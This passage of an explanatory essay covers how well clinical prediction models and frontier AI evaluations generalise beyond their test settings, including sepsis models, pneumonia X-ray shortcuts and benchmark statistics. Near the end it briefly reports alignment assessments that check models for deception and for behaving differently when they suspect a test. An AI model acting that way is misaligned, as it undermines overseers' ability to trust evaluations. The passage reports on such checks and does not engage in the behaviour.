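The formula is an approximation. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of k − 2 degrees of freedom an "ad hoc modification" to allow for the uncertainty in τ². The formula also assumes that true performance is normally distributed, which cannot hold exactly because an AUC cannot exceed 1. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* examines which scale makes that assumption most reasonable. One option is to convert each AUC to log-odds, apply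 the formula, and convert the result back. For the five hospitals this gives an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.90, so the choice of scale alone moves both ends by about 0.03.

A more serious doubt is that prediction intervals may be unreliable when they are based on few hospitals. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, compared the published methods in 3,024 simulated scenarios. If the whole meta-analysis were repeated many times, 95 percent prediction intervals should cover 95 percent of the true results on average, though any single interval may cover far more or far less. In a scenario with seven studies and large real differences between them, the Higgins formula and its variants covered only about 80 to 90 percent on average. A more elaborate method averaged close to 95 percent, but with five studies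 it did so mostly by producing intervals that were too wide, along with a few that missed much of the range of true results.

Mátrai and colleagues advise against reporting a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for systematic reviews, sets the minimum at five. The simulations covered treatment effects rather than AUCs, but their results depended on the number of studies and the size of the differences between them, which matter just as much for AUCs. A certifying body would be unwise to base a pass mark on the 0.67 from five hospitals.

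The interval applies only if the new hospital is of the same kind as those already studied, however many there are. Higgins and colleagues describe this condition as exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, one expects them to be similar but has no reason to predict which will be higher. If the five hospitals are university hospitals and the sixth is a rural clinic with older equipment, one does have a reason, so the interval does not apply.

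### A thrombosis model in 12 studies

In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) tested a model that estimates the probability of deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg. Thomas Debray and others had developed the model. The test used 12 studies, each with between 153 and 1,768 patients. Of the 10,014 patients in total, 1,897 had a clot.

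The measure of calibration was the number of clots the model predicted divided by the number that doctors found, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. Across the 12 studies, the average ratio was 1.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. The prediction interval for a new population was much wider, from 0.38 to 2.72. At the lower end, the model would predict 38 clots for every 100 that doctors found, and at the upper end 272.

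The summary interval thus covers the average ratio over populations like these 12, not the ratio in any particular one. Some studies had too many predicted clots and others too few, and these errors cancelled out in the average. With only 12 studies, the exact limits of 0.38 and 2.72 are somewhat uncertain, but there is little doubt that the ratio differs between populations. Many of the studies' own confidence intervals did not overlap, and Riley and colleagues attribute 97 percent of the variation in the estimates to real differences.

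The prediction interval for the AUC was 0.64 to 0.73, so the model would rank patients only moderately well almost anywhere. Riley and colleagues report that the model was inadequate and needed recalibration or more predictors.

As this case suggests, each measure needs its own interval. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* found no detectable variation in AUC between hospitals, but large variation in whether the model's predictions were too high or too low overall. Much of that variation came from a single hospital with few patients. A certificate that gave only an AUC would not show whether predictions were too high or too low overall.

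Calibration is often easier to repair than ranking. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model that another team tested in eight countries. The team measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as they should be. The slope's prediction interval was 0.41 to 1.58, but it narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08 after the team re-estimated the baseline death rate in each country, changing nothing else in the model. A certificate could reasonably cover a model with that adjustment, but every new country would need its own data on deaths before the certificate applied there.

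### More patients or more hospitals

Testing more patients makes each hospital's own figure more precise, but it doesn't replace testing at more hospitals. The number of patients a hospital needs depends heavily on how rare the condition is. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (Shah, De Wolf and colleagues, 2026) rearranges a standard formula to give this number directly. For a model with an AUC of 0.8, a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 302 patients if half of them have the condition and 4,252 if only 1.8 percent do.

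By the same formula, the standard error of 0.02 in the five-hospital example requires about 1,360 patients per hospital, or 6,800 in total, if one in ten has a clot. If the true spread between hospitals stayed the same, testing an unlimited number of patients at each of the five hospitals would leave the prediction interval at 0.67 to 0.93, to two decimal places. Spreading the 6,800 patients over 20 hospitals, with 340 at each, would narrow the interval to about 0.72 to 0.88, even though each hospital's standard error would double to 0.04.

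There is a limit to this, because 340 patients per hospital would include only 34 clots, too few to show much about any one hospital and far short of the 100 that researchers commonly recommend for a validation study. Small numbers are also a problem when a team leaves out one hospital at a time. Riley and colleagues point out that a model developed on too few patients will do badly at the omitted hospital for reasons unrelated to that hospital.

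One suggestion for datasets with hundreds of hospitals or practices is to hold out at least 20, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of populations and settings. Choosing for variety may exaggerate how much hospitals ordinarily differ, but for certification, overestimating that difference is safer than underestimating it.

Testing a model at many sites can give a precise estimate of its average performance while leaving its performance at a new site much less certain. QRISK2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, was tested in 364 British general practices. Its average AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide.

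### Case mix and the place of use

Some of this spread comes from differences in how varied the patients are. A group that contains both 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds is easier to rank than one in which everybody is about 60. Riley and colleagues cite a study of coronary heart disease models in which the AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A model can therefore be equally sound in two groups and still get a lower AUC in the more uniform one.

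Case mix can also make a model unsafe. The Wells score, which helps doctors rule out deep vein thrombosis, was developed on hospital outpatients. Of those it classed as low risk, 3 percent had a clot. When other researchers tested it on family doctors' patients, 12 percent of the low-risk group had one. The rate was higher because family doctors selected patients for suspected thrombosis in a different way.

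Case mix is only part of the explanation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also lists differences in how hospitals measure things, and changes in patients and measurements over time.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate the effect of case mix from faults in the model. They took 10,693 patients from five Dutch heart centres and predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure, leaving out one centre at a time. At four of the five centres the model did worse than in internal validation. The researchers then reweighted each centre's patients to resemble the development patients. The gap shrank or vanished at three of the four, which points to case mix as the cause. Much of it remained at the fourth, so something other than case mix was also lowering performance there.

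The right response to a gap of the first kind depends on where doctors will use the model. Poor results on unfamiliar patients elsewhere matter less if doctors will use it only at the centres that developed it. If they will use it at the new centre, where they will be treating those patients, Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model, or withholding its predictions for unfamiliar patients if there are only a few.

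In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) define the term as testing a model in the population and setting where people intend to use it. Their example is T-MACS, a model for detecting heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain, which its developers built and tested in Manchester. Those results are relevant to a Manchester hospital. A London hospital that wants to use the model needs a test in London, and using it across the UK requires tests at many UK hospitals and an estimate of how much the results differ between them. Tests of T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand were more demanding than a test in London would be, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform at a British hospital.

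External validation is therefore sometimes unnecessary. If a Manchester hospital wants a model for its own patients and has plenty of data on them, careful internal validation may be enough. Collins and colleagues also criticise journals that refuse to publish a new model without external validation. They call this policy "outdated and misinformed" because it can push researchers into testing on whatever small dataset is available. A developer who wants a certificate for hospitals in general, however, has no single home population and still needs results from many hospitals of the kinds the certificate will name.

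When researchers can't test a model where it will be used, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing the "validation gap", the difference between the patients in the test and the patients the model is for. Researchers can sometimes narrow this gap by reweighting the test results to match the intended patients. In the earlier example, they could use the blood test's detection rates for large and small clots to estimate its sensitivity at a hospital that sees mostly small ones. This works only if the test detects clots of a given size equally well at both hospitals, which remains an assumption until someone checks it.

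Part of the gap always remains, because doctors use a model after researchers have tested it. Sperrin and colleagues single out surgery and infectious disease as fields where conditions change enough to make a model poorly calibrated. They suggest either re-estimating the baseline risk from recent patients or updating the model and validating it again.

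## What testing at new hospitals has shown

Researchers have tested many finished models at new hospitals, and the results show how far the second premise holds. The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2022, and the models they examined are now outdated. The tests still matter because they revealed why performance changes from one hospital to the next, and reviews from 2025 and 2026 show that it continues to change.

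### A network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

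| Source of training images | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Performance was lower at new hospitals in all five comparisons, and in three of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital networks on images from Indiana, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

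The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC, 0.931, but this score was the most misleading because it came from testing on a mix of images from the two hospitals. When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images counted as pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at NIH. In the mixed set, about nine in ten images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten images without it came from NIH. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, knowing which hospital each came from is therefore usually enough to rank them correctly. When the researchers ranked the images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

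A network can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, because in a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

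The researchers then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the networks to use the hospital as a clue. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 percent, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 percent and NIH 0.1 percent, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

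In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in its development data but is not a sign of the disease. Shortcuts can exist even within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network told the two departments' images apart without error in 6,254 attempts. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they went through the images by hand.

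*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a hip fracture model that shows how much of a good result can come from a shortcut. The model's AUC was 0.78 on a random split. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

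### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that a patient who set off an alert had only a 12 percent chance of having sepsis.

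Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so this gap does not come only from moving the model to a new hospital. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. These figures do not show how much of the fall to 0.63 came from the change of hospital and how much from the change of reference standard.

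The timing of predictions matters because a model can use doctors' own actions as a shortcut. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation of the first version of the model. The AUC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once the evaluators left out predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment. The model may have been picking up the suspicions of doctors who had already ordered tests. However, Yang and colleagues caution that leaving out predictions also changes which patients remain, so the whole difference can't be attributed to those suspicions.

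Patients also differed between hospitals. A study of the first version covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to detect in people who are already very ill.

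Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model in live use on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that detected 60 percent of sepsis cases.

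| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that detects 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, where the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new model's performance still varied a good deal between sites. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, and only one of the four new results fell within that range. The cut-offs varied even more. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40 percent of cases.

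Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay. It did best at the two hospital systems where most cases began in the emergency department. The two systems with lower AUCs were specialist university centres with more complicated patients.

The study provides limited evidence about how the model would perform at a fifth health system, for two reasons. First, every system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, so the researchers tested four local versions and say they cannot comment on the unadjusted model. Second, four results are very few, however many patients they include. The prediction interval for a fifth system, calculated on the log-odds scale, runs from about 0.49 to 0.98, or from useless to nearly perfect.

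The way researchers count predictions can affect a model's measured performance more than the choice of hospital does. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the new model's scores in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Both figures describe the same model and patients, so an AUC on a certificate would be close to meaningless without a description of how predictions were counted.

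### How large the losses usually are

Systematic reviews give a better idea of what normally happens than single cases, which become famous because they are dramatic. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 studies of models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function in intensive care. Only 14 of the studies had tested a model externally, and Shi and colleagues write that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in those tests.

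The changes in their table of results were uneven. Twelve of the 14 studies gave both an internal and an external AUC, and the external figure was lower in eight, higher in three and much the same in one. The largest fall was from 0.787 to 0.656, and the largest rise was from 0.78 to 0.95. A rise is not necessarily a good sign. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can do better on outside data simply because somebody has selected clear examples and labelled them carefully, in which case the outside test is a poor guide to how the model would perform on ordinary patients.

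Results for delirium, an acute confusion common in hospital patients, are just as mixed. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies, 12 of which reported an external AUC. On external validation, the AUC of one intensive care model fell from 0.90 to 0.72, and that of a model for older patients on general wards fell from 0.81 to 0.69. But the AUC of a model for patients having orthopaedic surgery rose from 0.80 to 0.82, and that of a model developed on a very large intensive care dataset fell by only about 0.02.

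Some of the apparent losses in the delirium review are misleading. One study's apparent drop in AUC, from 0.919 to 0.721, is between two different algorithms, each the best performer on its dataset. The studies also identified delirium in different ways, including bedside questionnaires, billing codes and searches of patients' notes. The share of patients with delirium ranged from 1.4 to 28.4 percent.

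An older experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers treated every hospital alike. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) developed a model at each of ten US hospitals to predict death in intensive care, then tested each model at the other hospitals. The median change in AUC was a loss of only 0.018. The middle half of the changes ran from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, so AUC rose in at least a quarter of the tests. But the model from the hospital with the most patients typically lost 0.087, much more than the median loss across all models.

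Singh and colleagues also pooled hospitals into four US regions and tested models from one region in another. The median change in performance was then almost zero, and half of the changes were within about 0.017 of the median. Larger training samples may explain part of this improvement, since the regional models were trained on 5,000 stays and the hospital models on about 1,600. The result also describes average performance across a region, but a hospital buying a model needs to know how well it will work there.

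### Patients, measurements and labels

Shortcuts are only one reason that models perform worse at new hospitals, and the other reasons call for different remedies. Case mix, meaning the mix of patients tested, often explains a large part of the loss. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a study of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in external tests. After the researchers allowed for differences between the patients, the external figure rose to 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore came from testing the models on patients who were more alike, and so harder to rank.

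Measurements also differ between hospitals that appear to record the same fact. In a study of women with ovarian tumours at 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20 percent, depending on the clinician. A later survey found that some clinicians had asked about it more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what the term covered. A model trained on careless records can do worse on careful ones, because the same entry means something different.

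Labels are another source of disagreement. When seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they agreed unanimously on only 52. Zech and colleagues had a similar problem with Mount Sinai's images, because their software counted an image as showing pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. They believe that this and sicker patients contributed to the 34.2 percent pneumonia rate there.

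A certifying body would have to treat these causes differently. It can compare the patients at two hospitals in advance and expect a lower AUC at the hospital whose patients are more alike. It can also require both to use the same definition of the disease. Shortcuts are harder to detect, because a table of patients' ages and diagnoses doesn't show whether a model is relying on differences between scanners. Often the first sign is a poor result at another hospital.

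### Devices cleared on evidence from few hospitals

Medical devices already on the market often have little public evidence of this kind. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and Daneshjou, 2021) reviewed the FDA's public records on 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. According to VentureBeat's *Some FDA-approved AI medical devices are not adequately evaluated, Stanford study says*, 126 of them had undergone only retrospective studies, which use records of care already given. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients. Stanford University reports that companies had tested many of the devices at only one or two sites.

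Wu and colleagues also trained their own models to detect a collapsed lung, using images from the NIH, Stanford and a Boston hospital. PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* reports that models which performed well on NIH patients did much worse on patients from the other two sites.

Later counts cover many more devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found site locations in the public summaries of only 127, or 18.4 percent. The median among those was four sites, too few to give the five results that the Cochrane Handbook requires for a prediction interval. A buyer can't tell from the other summaries whether the company tested at one hospital or several.

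By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. These figures count trials, not test sites, so they do not show whether companies now test at more hospitals than they did in 2020. They do show that the medical practice on which the proposed AI certificate is modelled is not yet routine for AI devices.

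### Whether each hospital should test for itself

Some researchers conclude from results like these that external validation is the wrong thing to ask for. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Ben Van Calster and colleagues, takes the mildest version of this view. It argues that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients differ, measurements differ and both change over time. It still calls for more external studies, covering many places, and a local study before any hospital starts using a model.

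Researchers tested a model for predicting death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was a respectable 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, a new group could be expected to have between 23 and 189. A hospital would need to know where it fell in that range before relying on the predictions.

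Youssef and colleagues (2023) call for replacing external validation with recurring local validation. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly afterwards. On this view, a good result from elsewhere is of limited use because it doesn't show how well the model works at the hospital about to use it, or reveal when performance there later declines.

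Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, question whether a model should have to work at every hospital. They argue that a model that helps patients at one hospital is worth having even if it fails at the next, and that requiring it to work everywhere may mean giving up the local detail that makes it useful. They would rather researchers work out when, how and why a model works.

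The Epic results support local testing, since no study of other hospitals would have shown that Michigan's cut-off should be 14. But a local test can miss faults that cause errors only after something at the hospital changes. Suppose Mount Sinai had adopted a pneumonia network that relied partly on which department's machine had taken the image. The network would have passed every local test until the hospital replaced its machines. Repeated testing would then have detected the failure, but only after the network had begun misdiagnosing patients. A test in Indiana could have exposed the weakness beforehand.

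Small hospitals also have too few patients for a useful local test. With 39 cases of pneumonia in Indiana, the confidence interval for the NIH network ran from 0.64 to 0.81, too wide to distinguish a poor model from a fairly good one. Such a hospital has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and a study of many hospitals at least shows how much they differ. If the differences are small, the hospital can use the model with some confidence after a modest local check, but if they are large, it needs to collect more cases first.

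Testing at more hospitals doesn't, however, expose a shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube. A model that has learned to recognise tubes could do well at any number of hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to models that rely on doctors' orders, because doctors everywhere order tests when they are worried. The remedy in both cases is to test the model on patients at the stage of care where doctors will use it.

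### A range for similar hospitals, for a limited time

The second premise is that performance at several unseen sites predicts performance at the next one. The evidence contradicts this if the prediction is a single figure. The performance of Singh and colleagues' models improved at some hospitals and fell at others, and results at Epic's three sites were a poor guide to results at the next four. Results from several sites can support a predicted range, but only for hospitals similar to those in the study. With only four results, as in the latest Epic study, that range can be too wide to be useful.

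A validation result can also go out of date. Researchers followed EuroSCORE, a model from before the current generation of AI that predicts death after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. By the end it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent did. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline over those years. A certificate that covered only this ranking could have stayed valid for the whole decade, but one that covered the predicted risks would have been badly wrong by the end.

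Image models can lose accuracy much faster, though the reason is not always clear. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues developed a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024). Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, from a period ending in January 2022. The two periods overlapped by almost a year, so time may explain only part of the difference.

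A defensible medical certificate would therefore specify the kind of hospital, the stage of care, the definition of the disease and the way of counting predictions. It would give a range for each measure and an expiry date, and it would be valid only while the model stayed the same. A certificate for the Epic model would also have to require local adjustment, because the four-system study tested the model only with it.

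## What frontier AI evaluations claim about generalisation

A certificate for a sepsis model can name the hospitals it covers because the model has one purpose. A frontier AI system has thousands of uses, and the claims people base on its test results vary widely in scope. Developers make many of these claims in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested and what evidence connects the two.

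### How far the claims reach

The narrowest generalisation claim is that a system would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues estimated how well 22 frontier models would do on such questions. They used three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), including GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. To support this narrow claim, evaluators need enough questions, a fair selection of them, and some assurance that the models were not trained on them.

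Claims about an ability go further, because they also cover tasks that were not in the test. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the two have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". It cites its own suite of evaluations and named tests such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, but "overall" also covers hacking and defence tasks outside that suite. The natural check is for somebody else to choose other tasks and see whether the new models still beat the older ones. Because the claim only ranks Anthropic's models against each other, it needs less evidence than a claim that one of them can break into a particular kind of network.

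Some claims extend a result to a different system on the same tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A few trusted partners get Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. An automated assessment found little misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that because the underlying model is the same, "Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar". That is plausible, but safeguards can change how a system responds. Running the same assessment on Fable 5 would test the claim directly. Claims that a result carries over to another scaffold or language also need to be tested with that scaffold or in that language.

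Other claims concern real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in computer use and in "long-horizon knowledge work", meaning office work that takes many steps. Readers will reasonably expect those gains in their own jobs. The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns people to do their ordinary work with the old model or the new one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that such a trial specify the people, tasks, organisation and AI set-up to which its findings should apply, and warns against short artificial tasks. Benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a trial. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites work by Meimandi and others, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

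The broadest claims are about behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested, some of which would be too dangerous to create. In the same Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Such a rating can therefore get worse even if every benchmark score stays the same. The evidence for the rating has to be indirect, such as tests in many different environments, checks on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and records of incidents after release. For Opus 5, Anthropic argued partly by comparison with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It said that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties.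 The European Union's code of practice has formal rules for this type of argument, which can be no stronger than the assessment of the earlier model.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Even the narrowest claim is easy to misread, because evaluators usually report only the percentage of questions answered correctly. Keller and colleagues show that this percentage can represent either benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, or generalised accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

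Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each would give the same answers every time the evaluator repeated the test.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A scores 60 percent and B scores 55 percent on these 100 questions. A's five-point lead on this set is certain, because a second run would give the same result.

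It is much less clear whether A is better on similar questions in general. Only the 25 questions on which the models differ provide evidence about this, and A answered 15 of them correctly and B the other 10. If the two models were equally good across the wider population of questions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in generalised accuracy runs from about 5 points in B's favour to 15 points in A's. With 400 questions in the same proportions, the interval would only just exclude zero.

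NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore correctly rank two models on its own questions and still give little reason to expect the same order on new ones.

Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 4.9 points for model A. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the model's 60 percent score, from about 50 to 70 percent. That interval is valid for generalised accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is exactly 60 percent in this example.

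Real models often answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so evaluators may ask each question several times. With n questions and k attempts at each, the uncertainty in generalised accuracy has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions ÷ n) + (variance within questions ÷ (n × k))

Uncertainty about generalised accuracy comes from the choice of questions and from the model's inconsistency on each one. Only the inconsistency affects uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. Suppose there are 100 questions, with a variance of 0.10 between questions and 0.14 within them. The margin of error for generalised accuracy is 9.6 points with one attempt per question and 6.6 points with ten. More attempts could never bring it below 6.2 points. Similarly, testing unlimited patients at each of the five hospitals would not have reduced the differences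 between hospitals.

### A random effect for each question

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM. A simple version looks like this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

Here p is the probability that the model answers the question correctly on one attempt. Ability is a single number for each model. Easiness is a random effect, so the method treats each question's value as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, much as the medical calculation treated each hospital's true AUC.

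Evaluators estimate the models' abilities and the spread of question easiness from all the answers together. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p, the probability of a correct answer, over the benchmark's own questions, while generalised accuracy is the average of p over the whole distribution of question easiness. Suppose a model's ability is 1 and the standard deviation of easiness is 2. The model has a 73 percent chance of answering a question of average easiness correctly, but its generalised accuracy is 65 percent, because hard questions lower its success rate by more than easy ones raise it.

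The 22 models were tested on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, which NIST notes can expose faults in a benchmark's design.

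The method also distinguishes between benchmarks with similar average scores. A set of the tested models scored roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions than results on the logic problems, but less between repeated attempts at the same question. An evaluator who wanted a better estimate would therefore gain more from writing new questions for the table task, but more from repeating questions for the logic task.

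### When the questions are not a sample

These calculations assume that the benchmark's questions are a sample from the population the claim is about. If the benchmark leaves out a kind of question, no statistical model can correct for the omission.

Few benchmark developers select questions in a way that justifies generalising from the scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. Of these, 12.3 percent relied entirely on convenience samples (data that was easy to get), another 27.0 percent relied on them in part, and only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict performance on problems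 with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

The questions in health benchmarks can be far from the intended use. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks. Only 5.5 percent were about managing a chronic disease, and only 4.6 percent referred to people over 65. In the United States, chronic conditions are the main reason for 39 percent of visits to doctors' offices.

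A model that answers 60 percent of chronic-disease questions and 90 percent of all others correctly would score 88.4 percent on a benchmark with the six benchmarks' mix of questions. If 39 percent of the questions concerned chronic disease, as in doctors' offices, it would score 78.3 percent. With 18,707 questions, the margin of error on the first score would be less than half a point, but like the confidence interval for the blood test, it does not reflect the effect of the mix.

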